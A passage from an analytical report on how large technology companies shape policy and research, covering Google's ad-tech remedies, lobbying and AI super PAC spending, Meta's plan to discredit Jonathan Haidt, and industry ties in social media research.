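Brinkema also considered AI, which she thought could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web. One critic told AdExchanger that she had given too little weight to the harm Google's own AI search was doing to publishers. If AI answers keep readers away from news sites, that could justify either leaving a shrinking market alone or quickly giving publishers a better deal.

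Brinkema also considered timing, saying during closing arguments that behavioral remedies could go ahead during an appeal while a sale most likely could not, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. She had raised the question of possible buyers as well, noting that a purchase by Microsoft would need its own antitrust review.

Montoya describes the main changes she ordered:

- Publishers that use DFP no longer have to use AdX to reach Google Ads' customers.
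- DFP must work with other exchanges in the same way as it works with AdX, and share live auction data with them.
- Google Ads may not steer bids to AdX or DFP unless that serves the advertiser's own goals.
- A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance.

The rules will last six years, twice what Google first offered but far less than the 15 years the plaintiffs wanted. Brinkema rejected nearly all the provisions against retaliation and left DV360 out of the orders on data sharing. Montoya adds that Brinkema gave little weight to evidence that Google had replaced old tactics with new ones and had violated remedies in other countries. In Brinkema's view, courts don't break up a company just to be certain it won't offend again.

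The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presents the outcome as a victory. The department lost its main demand, so it has an obvious reason to praise what remains. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the remedies fall short of the offences. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief in favour of a sale.

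### Europe's different answer

The European Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own ad technology. It objected to a practice much like Last Look, in which DFP gave AdX the best bid from its rivals in advance. The Commission also found that Google dominated the market for the tools advertisers use to buy ads and had used them to favour AdX, whereas the American government had failed to prove its case about those tools.

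The fine was about $3.5 billion, or six weeks of Google's revenue from ads on other companies' sites and apps. The Commission's preliminary view was that only a sale of part of Google's services would end the conflict of interest. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with Brinkema's ruling.

Much of the disagreement is about what a remedy should achieve. The Commission wanted to remove Google's reason to favour AdX, a reason that will remain as long as one company owns both sides of the sale. Brinkema wanted to stop particular conduct and let rivals in. Her approach depends on a monitor who can detect favouritism in auctions that last a fraction of a second. The Commission's approach would need less monitoring afterwards, but the Commission had not ordered a sale when Brinkema ruled, so nobody knows whether a sale would have overcome the problems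 she described.

### The unfinished judgment

Brinkema gave the parties 30 days to submit a joint final judgment, setting out both versions wherever they disagreed. They disagreed about timing, the monitor's powers and access to data. The government wanted AdX open to rivals within six months and Google wanted twelve (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months, or longer if local law required it. If the six years run from the date of the judgment, those publishers might have the full benefit for only four.

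By early December 2026 Brinkema had apparently not entered a final judgment, and neither side seems to have appealed the remedies. Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) reported that Google has sought to challenge the 2025 ruling. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the Justice Department has left open an appeal of her refusal to order a sale. Google has a reason to appeal even though it avoided a breakup, because publishers and competitors can use the finding of illegality in their own suits, and American antitrust law lets them claim three times their losses.

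### What Google gained by fighting

The remedies ruling came three years and seven months after the government sued. If the final judgment took effect in January 2027, rivals would get AdX's bids between July 2027 and January 2028, up to five years after the suit began. In the meantime, Google has been able to keep charging its AdX fee. If competition would have cut that fee from 20% to 10%, each year of delay earns Google an extra $100 million for every $1 billion that advertisers spend through AdX. The total is uncertain because nobody knows how far the fee would have fallen. Part of the delay came from the court's schedule, as Brinkema took more than nine months to rule after the closing arguments.

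Google may have fought so hard over a small part of its revenue because it had more at stake than the fee. Losing AdX could have weakened Google Ads. A forced sale would also have set a precedent for the search business, which earns over seven times as much as all of Google's ads on other companies' sites and apps.

Complexity seems to have helped Google too. Brinkema cited it as a reason against a sale, and Google had created some of that complexity by building the server and the exchange to work together. Her concern about disrupting the market also resembles structural power, since the more publishers rely on a system, the more cautious a judge will be about changing it. Montoya objects that the market was undisrupted only because a monopolist controlled it.

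However, Brinkema may simply have weighed the evidence and found a sale unnecessary. Google says in its brief that all the government's fact witnesses accepted that Google's remedies would restore competition if the company followed them, and that the government's lead economist, questioned by Brinkema, agreed that a sale wouldn't be needed if behavioral remedies were well made and enforced. These are Google's summaries, and the condition in each is the main point in dispute, but the admissions are still awkward for the government, which wanted a breakup. PubMatic, which runs an exchange that competes with AdX, told AdExchanger that it expected the remedies to create a level playing field.

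The legal reason about tying would also have applied to a much simpler product. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, which suggests that American courts are generally reluctant to order companies to sell parts of their business. Complexity probably strengthened Google's position but did not decide the case by itself.

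AdX's fee will be one test of whether Brinkema was right. It stayed at 20% for years while cheaper exchanges were available. If publishers can now choose freely among exchanges, the fee should fall well before the six years are over.

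## What lobbying and campaign data show

Companies that want to change a law make much of their case in private meetings, whereas Google and the US government argued over ad technology in open court. Outsiders have to reconstruct these lobbying efforts from spending disclosures, election filings, written comments and interviews.

### What the records leave out

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. They don't have to report what they asked for or how they divided the money among those subjects. Meta spent $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 on subjects that included children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). People outside the company can't tell how much of that was spent on defending its feeds.

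A lobbying filing that lists the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before Congress, doesn't show whether the company wanted to strengthen, weaken or defeat it. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that Meta tried to add a clause giving the industry immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, so this is an opponent's account. If the account is right, the clause could have ended thousands of lawsuits, and nobody could have detected it from spending totals.

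The spending totals depend on how they are counted. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026. Issue One's figures for the same companies and months add up to $4.4 million. One group may have included fees to outside lobbying firms that the other left out.

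In the European Union, companies declare a yearly lobbying budget in a public register. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, points out that the law doesn't require them to register and that there are no effective sanctions.

Election filings name donors and the candidates they helped, but a donor can give through a little-known company. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that one AI fund routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

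### What the companies spend

Issue One compiled these federal lobbying totals from official filings. The 2025 column comes from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*.

| | 2025 (millions) | April–June 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 | $6.0 |
| Alphabet | $16.6 | $5.3 |
| Microsoft | $10.1 | $3.0 |
| ByteDance and TikTok | $8.3 | $1.9 |
| Nvidia | $5.0 | $1.3 |
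| OpenAI | $3.0 | $1.2 |
| Snap | $1.0 | $0.2 |
| X | $0.7 | $0.2 |

Other counts put Alphabet's 2025 total at $13.1 million, perhaps because the company files through several subsidiaries (Fortune, 2026). Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Its total for the first nine months was about $19 million, slightly less than in the same period of 2025.

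AI developers started lobbying late, but their spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent almost $2 million in the second quarter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that Washington lobbyists took in nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 from clients of all kinds.

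In Brussels, Meta again declares the most lobbying spending of the big technology companies, at €10 million a year, followed by Amazon at €9 million and Apple at €8 million. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that large technology companies declared €73 million in total in 2026, more than the banks. LobbyControl (2026), a German campaign group that helped compile the figures, counted only organizations that declare at least €1 million. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) covers the whole digital industry, where spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. Ten companies and associations accounted for about a third of the 2025 total, based on figures from Euronews (2025).

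These budgets are tiny next to the companies' income. Meta took in as much as its entire 2025 lobbying budget in about 70 minutes.

### Does spending follow dependence?

The contest model predicts that a company with more to lose will spend more. A rough test is to divide each company's 2025 lobbying spending by its revenue. The table adds Amazon, which spent $17.9 million on lobbying according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Microsoft's revenue is for the year to June 2025, Nvidia's is for the year to January 2026, and OpenAI's is an estimate from press reports.

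| | Main source of revenue | Revenue (billions) | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | $13 | $230 |
| Snap | Advertising | $6 | $170 |
| Meta | Advertising | $201 | $131 |
| Alphabet | Advertising | $403 | $41 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | $282 | $36 |
| Amazon | Shopping and cloud computing | $717 | $25 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | $216 | $23 |

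Company size alone explains little of the difference in lobbying spending. Amazon has more than three times Meta's revenue but spends a third less on lobbying. Companies that depend on one system for their revenue tend to rank near the top for lobbying. Meta, which gets 98% of its revenue from advertising, spends three times as much on lobbying per dollar of revenue as Alphabet, which gets 73% from advertising.

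The pattern is weaker than it looks, though. Any company that lobbies needs a few lobbyists, which makes small companies like Snap seem unusually keen to lobby. Nvidia gets about nine tenths of its revenue from data-centre products, so it is nearly as dependent as Meta, yet it comes last.

Changes over time suggest a better explanation, which is that lobbying spending seems to respond to what governments threaten to do. In 2025, when Washington was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China, the company spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying as in 2024. Meta's dependence on advertising barely changed over the same period, but its lobbying spending rose by 8% in 2025 and then dipped in early 2026. This pattern fits the model, since a company has nothing at stake until somebody proposes a restriction. Seven companies are too few for a proper statistical test. A good test would compare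 each company's spending on each bill with what the bill would cost it, but American filings don't make that possible.

### The attempt to ban targeted advertising

The EU's Digital Services Act gave opponents of targeted advertising a chance to end it across Europe. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider phasing out targeted advertising and eventually banning it. The Commission's draft that December instead required platforms to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and explain why the user was seeing it.

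In February 2021 the EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, urged lawmakers to phase out advertising that relies on pervasive tracking. The Tracking-Free Ads Coalition, a group of members of the European Parliament, campaigned for the same change. They favoured contextual advertising, in which an ad for running shoes appears beside an article about marathons, regardless of who is reading.

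Google, Meta and IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, opposed a ban. They argued that small businesses depend on cheap, precise targeting, that advertising pays for free services, and that EU data protection law already limits what companies may do with personal data. The first argument has some merit. Without such targeting, a wedding photographer in Ghent would waste most of a small budget on people who aren't getting married, and might find few local wedding articles to advertise beside. But the photographer competes with other local photographers in ad auctions, so part of the gain from better targeting goes to the platform as higher prices.

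Some of the resistance to the wider law was calculated. A Google plan leaked in 2020 set out a 60-day campaign that included stirring up opposition to Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, and enlisting allies in the American government. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized to Breton.

In January 2022 the Parliament voted to restrict the use of minors' data and sensitive data for advertising, but not for a general ban on targeted advertising. Negotiators settled the final text that April. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not target anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. They can still target adults using other data, for example by showing ads for hiking boots to someone who watches videos about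 the Alps. The largest platforms must offer a version of their feeds that doesn't use profiling.

Kausche and Weiss argue in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* that the platforms got their way on the law as a whole because they quietly shaped the options that lawmakers considered. The outcome on advertising partly supports this. A general ban would have put most of Meta's European revenue in doubt, while the two bans that passed affect a small part of it. But the Commission's first draft contained neither ban, so the industry ended up with tighter rules than those first proposed. Many lawmakers may also have believed the argument about small businesses without Google's influence.

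*Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) traces five strategies that companies used to influence the law, using official documents obtained through freedom of information requests, the EU register and watchdog reports. Researchers can use such sources to establish who met officials and what they argued, but rarely to establish that an official would otherwise have decided differently.

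### Influence through expertise

AI is hard for officials to understand, and the companies that build it know the most about it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how this might lead to regulatory capture for their paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

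Interviews can uncover private influence that leaves no written record. But these numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, which may differ from how often the channel works. The seventeen experts all study or practise AI policy, so they may also share assumptions.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these worries, that companies swamp regulators with technical evidence. When a US agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They discarded very short comments, attachments and mass mailings, which left 2,664, and used an AI model to identify every source each commenter cited. About four in five of the citations it identified were correct when checked against comments labelled by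 hand.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which cited mainly websites. Trade associations cited three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

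Companies weren't unusually likely to cite their own work, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators with information. They add that companies calling for "evidence-based policymaking" supplied notably little evidence. That criticism may be too harsh, because a company that describes an unpublished test of its own model gives the agency information no university could supply, even if it cites nothing. A company with good private access to officials also has less need to make its case in a public comment.

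It is uncertain how much the comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a comment, it had made no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues also cite other research that found businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do.

Companies can also influence regulation through what they build. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, 2025) analyses how companies use privacy and safety techniques in legal and political argument. A company that trains a model on synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, may claim that privacy law no longer applies. Another may cite its own safety tests as a reason to leave oversight to voluntary standards that the industry controls.

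Yew and Judge rely on legal reasoning and examples, so they show that safety techniques can serve this purpose but not how often companies intend them to. A safety test can both help users and be convenient for lobbyists. Any claim that a test makes outside inspection unnecessary deserves scrutiny, because nobody can judge that claim without inspecting the test.

### The campaign against state AI laws

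Since 2025, several AI developers and investors have tried to persuade the federal government to override state AI laws. They say that 50 sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones, and slow the United States in its competition with China. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comparable law, so overriding the states would leave many risks unregulated.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, according to Minkin of Issue One, although they also lobbied on many other issues. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

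The ban on state AI laws clearly failed in Congress. Soon afterwards, Issue One reported that President Trump was preparing executive orders to keep federal AI funds from states with restrictive rules. Supporters of the ban got more of what they wanted that December, when Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Issue One calls the order a moratorium, which overstates it, since a president can't repeal a state's law.

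The order gave a leading role to David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the president on AI. Issue One says that Sacks and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. The same companies were spending heavily on lobbying throughout, so the amount of lobbying doesn't explain the order or the Senate vote very well, and who held office probably mattered more.

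### The delay in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The duties for most of these systems were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

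Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) argues that the Commission's proposals for the Omnibus echoed what large American companies had asked for. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence because many others wanted the same thing. European companies including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, for example, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's stated reason for a delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which was true. Lobbying may still have had an effect, because the Commission could have dealt with late standards in other ways, such as delaying only the duties that relied on them.

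The two campaign groups make a similar claim about feeds in *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* (2026). They say the industry is trying to weaken or stop the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which could restrict addictive design. If the law reaches a vote, researchers can compare its drafts with the companies' requests.

### Two political funds

For the 2026 congressional elections, the AI industry set up super PACs, political funds that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it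 $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, set out to counter Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. That condition has limited effect, because the gift can free up other donors' money for elections. Anthropic said that companies building AI have a responsibility to help ensure that it serves the public.

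Anthropic and OpenAI both get nearly all their income from AI models, yet their leaders funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation, so revenue dependence alone can't determine a company's position. Anthropic might gain commercially from rules that it already meets and its rivals don't, and investors in dozens of AI companies might gain from having few rules. But Ball argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. The donations could reflect commercial calculation, beliefs shaped by financial interest, or honest disagreement.

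The two networks fought hardest over the seat sought by Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for developers of advanced AI. He ran in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future, which wants fewer AI rules, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which supports rules, spent about $15 million in his favour, according to Stan. Sledge puts the combined sum slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped to elect another candidate who favours rules.

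After that, the funds grew cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won.

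Spending on safe seats makes a fund look more powerful than it is, because a fund that backed only safe incumbents could win every race without changing any result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund that served as a model for the AI funds. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

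White also explains that a fund would want such a record because much of its power comes from legislators who fear it will spend against them next time. An impressive success rate might therefore change votes in Congress even if the money changed no elections, while public defeats weaken the threat.

The defeats don't prove that the money had no effect on voters. Democrats won control of Congress, and in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes some of their success to anger over AI data centres. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, or by less if nobody had been able to connect her with the AI industry. To measure the effect, a fund would have to randomly choose which of several similar races to enter, and no fund has a reason to do that.

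Some donors had changed their minds before the vote. During the summer, Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political funds, according to Anastasakos. A spokesperson said this was part of "adjustments". Brockman reportedly cancelled a further gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

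The money may even have helped the industry's opponents. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it has an interest in showing that the issue wins votes. Most of the ads were about the cost of living, data centres or corruption, but one in North Carolina attacked the Republican candidate Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

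## Public relations and influence over research

Besides lobbying legislators, companies try to change what journalists, judges and the public believe. Scientists are important to this effort because people trust them more than they trust press officers.

### A plan to discredit a critic

In October 2026, internal Meta documents became public in the federal lawsuits over harm to teenagers, after the judge rejected the company's claim that the documents were confidential legal advice. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that Meta had set a goal of turning academics against Jonathan Haidt. Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s.

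Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026), which reprints part of a Guardian article, quotes minutes from 8 March 2023. Meta staff doubted that they could co-opt other academics, so they discussed how to "enrage them" until the media stopped finding Haidt credible. The minutes attribute this goal to "Curtiss", apparently Curtiss Cobb, then a vice-president of research at Meta. Staff had in mind a quiet "whisper strategy" and also talked about debunking a blog post in which Haidt had reviewed the research.

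One executive hoped to get "Gellman" to write a take-down piece. In *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) takes the name to mean Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. Gelman says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. The Guardian could not tell whether Meta acted on any of these ideas.

Andy Stone responded to earlier documents by saying that the full record would show real changes, but this does not address a plan to secretly influence Haidt's colleagues. A better defence is that staff propose many things in meetings that nobody carries out. Auerbach (2026), in *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach*, points out that the people involved were members of a research team, not Meta's top executives. Cobb has a doctorate in sociology and may have sincerely thought that Haidt's review was poor.

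Sincere disagreement would explain why Meta staff wanted to debunk Haidt, but not why they wanted to do it quietly through other people. Meta could have published a rebuttal under its own name, but readers would have discounted it because of its source, which is presumably why staff wanted others to make the case.

Meta already had reason to worry about Haidt in 2023, and it had more after his book *The Anxious Generation* came out in 2024 and helped inspire Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. Reason (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Haidt briefed some of the state attorneys general who sued Meta.

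### Scholars who disagreed with Haidt anyway

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* and wrote that science does not support its claim that digital technology is causing an epidemic of mental illness. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026), she says that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says about it. She thinks violence, economic hardship and pressure at school predict teenagers' problems better than social media does. The number of American children who lost a parent to guns or drug overdoses more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, the period when Haidt thinks phones were doing harm.

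*Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026) collects objections to Haidt's account from Odgers and five other researchers. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more, so a correlation between phone use and distress doesn't show which causes which. The average effects in studies are very small, and trends in other countries don't fit Haidt's account well. The pamphlet is openly partisan, with a cover line about experts fighting back, but it draws on peer-reviewed work.

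danah boyd, who spent years at Microsoft's research arm, reached a similar view by listening to teenagers and through work with Crisis Text Line, a counselling service. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026), boyd calls Meta "unethical to the core" but argues that technology does not explain the problems teenagers face. For some of those who text the service in their worst moments, losing a phone would mean losing their way to get help.

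Odgers also cites a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, which found small effects and weak associations between social media and health. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) summarizes documents in which Meta staff hoped to get credit for proposing a National Academies assessment of social media and young people, and to "greatly shape" its questions. If that failed, they would work with another group and keep evaluations of product features out of the study. Companies often suggest questions to scientific bodies, and the plans don't show that Meta changed the committee's findings. But the plan to exclude product features suggests that Meta didn't want to find out whether they did harm.

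Showing that the plan against Haidt had an effect would require evidence that Meta approached a scholar or journalist who then wrote something they wouldn't have written otherwise. The scholars' disagreement with Haidt is not such evidence, since Odgers, for example, co-wrote a paper on exaggerated fears about teenagers and technology in 2015, eight years before the meeting. But the scholars' denials can't entirely rule out an effect, because a company can recommend a scholar's work to reporters without telling the scholar.

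The exposure of the plan hurt independent critics. According to Odgers, the London *Times* suggested that Meta had paid her and others to criticize Haidt. Heer found no direct reference to Odgers in the meeting notes and says the article never claimed that Meta had paid her, although it made her criticism look suspicious. In a second post, *'No One Paid Me to Disagree With Jonathan Haidt'* (Heer, 2026), he says he believes the critics but expects that many readers won't.

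Such suspicion predates the documents. As a graduate student, boyd reviewed research on online dangers for a task force and found that the dangers did not match politicians' fears about predators. By boyd's account, Connecticut's attorney general asked for different data, and a television reporter later spent weeks looking for signs that boyd had falsified results for the technology industry, but found none and dropped the story.

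Scholars can't prove that nobody privately influenced them. This also hurts Meta, because its defence in court depends partly on independent researchers who find small effects.

### How honest studies can mislead

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used a mathematical model to study what happens when an industry promotes only the research that suits its interests. In the model, every scientist is honest and no results are faked.

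Suppose a feature of an app is harmful, but 30 of 100 small studies fail to detect the harm by chance. A legislator who reads ten of the studies at random will see about seven that find harm. If the company then sends all 30 studies that found nothing, the legislator will have read about 37 different studies, 30 of which suggest the feature is safe. Larger studies would miss the harm less often, so the company would have fewer to send.

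*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways companies can influence research without fraud. A company can fund researchers whose honest methods tend to produce results that favor it. Drug companies, for example, supported scientists whose methods made certain drugs for irregular heartbeat look safe, and the funding helped those scientists become prominent. A company can also fund good research on other causes of a problem its product contributes to, as Coca-Cola did with studies of exercise and obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think social media companies do something similar when they support research on why users share false news rather than on how feeds spread it.

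The choice of statistical standard can also affect which results count as significant. In one experiment, people who left Facebook before the 2020 election were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The chance of seeing so large a difference by luck was 1.5%, but the researchers did not count the result as significant because they applied a stricter standard, as is normal when testing many outcomes. The result would have been significant under the looser standard that Meta had used in its own research on the benefits of Facebook. The fault therefore lies more with that earlier research.

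All these examples are ones that Bak-Coleman and colleagues picked to support an argument. They don't show how common the methods are.

### Company ties in leading journals

For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, then searched public records for links between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a paper as tied to industry if at least one author had worked for one of these companies, received money from it or published with its staff within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

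| | Share with a tie |
|---|---|
| All papers | 49% |
| All papers, counting only ties that a reader could find in the paper | 20% |
| Papers that declared no competing interests | 42% |
| Individual authors | 21% |
| Academic editors who handled the papers | 34% |

About 29% of the papers had ties that did not appear in the paper itself. The researchers checked every funding and employment tie by hand. They probably missed many, because public records showed company funding for only 14% of the years in which the editors' CVs listed it.

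A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Those who had published six or more of the papers almost always had a tie to the companies.

When editors and reviewers are included, the researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie at some stage between writing and publication. This figure is less reliable. Journals rarely name reviewers, so the estimate relies on 82 who agreed to be named, and they may not be typical.

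A tie is also much weaker than a bribe. Under this definition, a paper on Facebook could count as tied if a sociologist who worked on it had published one paper with a Google engineer four years earlier. The study did not test whether tied papers reached friendlier conclusions about the companies, but it found that they covered different subjects. More of them than expected were about why people share misinformation, and fewer were about how platforms' structure affects what spreads. Among papers on mental health, the subject of the dispute over Haidt, the share with ties was about average.

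Companies may have steered scientists towards some subjects, or they may have supported scientists who already worked on them. It is also unclear whether ties to companies help scientists publish in top journals or whether companies seek out scientists who are already prominent. The researchers have not released their data because they could not anonymize it, so others can't easily check the coding. They disclose some ties of their own, including that West was on the staff of a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received no money from it.

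The Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) quotes Bak-Coleman's proposal that journals audit their published social media papers and correct those that broke their rules. The preprint also suggests that independent authors explain what they mean by "no competing interests", for example that they have never taken money from a social media company. That would have given Odgers a specific statement to cite when the *Times* article appeared.

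### The comparison with tobacco

In December 1953, after newspapers reported research that linked cigarettes to cancer, tobacco executives agreed to counter it with other research. They set up a research committee and promoted independent studies whose findings helped the industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this history with the way large technology companies fund universities. According to a summary in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a large majority of the computer science professors in that study had at some point worked for these companies or received their money.

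The comparison with tobacco companies is useful for understanding methods of influence. Tobacco companies showed that an industry can delay regulation for decades without winning the scientific argument, as long as the science seems unsettled. O'Connor says that academics who work with technology companies have complained about the comparison and told her that their friends at Meta are good people. They may well be, but selective funding can influence research even when the people involved have good intentions.

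Google pays computer scientists largely because it wants better software and future employees, whereas a cigarette company had few uses for a study of lung disease apart from defending cigarettes. A high share of industry-funded professors in computer science is therefore weaker evidence of an attempt to influence policy than it would be in tobacco research.

The products also differ. Smoking makes a person many times more likely to get lung cancer, while studies of social media find small average effects and some benefits. Tobacco companies had strong evidence of the danger they denied. The notes about Haidt show that Meta's staff wanted to damage a critic, but they don't show that the staff privately thought he was right.

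Other documents describe conduct closer to the tobacco case. O'Connor reports that Meta's researchers were frustrated because lawyers kept stopping them from studying the mental health of young users. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study with questions only about positive outcomes. These accounts and the cancelled experiment on quitting Facebook suggest that Meta sometimes avoided finding out how its products affected users.

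Technology companies have more control over the data scientists need than tobacco companies had. Doctors could count cancers among smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but researchers who want to know what a social media feed showed to a million teenagers have to ask the company that runs it.

### The dispute over the 2020 election studies

Meta's largest collaboration with outside academics, on the 2020 US election, was supposed to limit the company's influence over the research. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over what the papers concluded. But Meta had picked the two academic leads, who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed its approval. Michael Wagner, a professor who served as the project's independent monitor, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

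The main dispute is over the test of a newest-first feed. People who got that feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made Facebook's ranking look comparatively good. But Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, and some of them changed the ranking. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the usual feed during the study, so readers might misinterpret the results.

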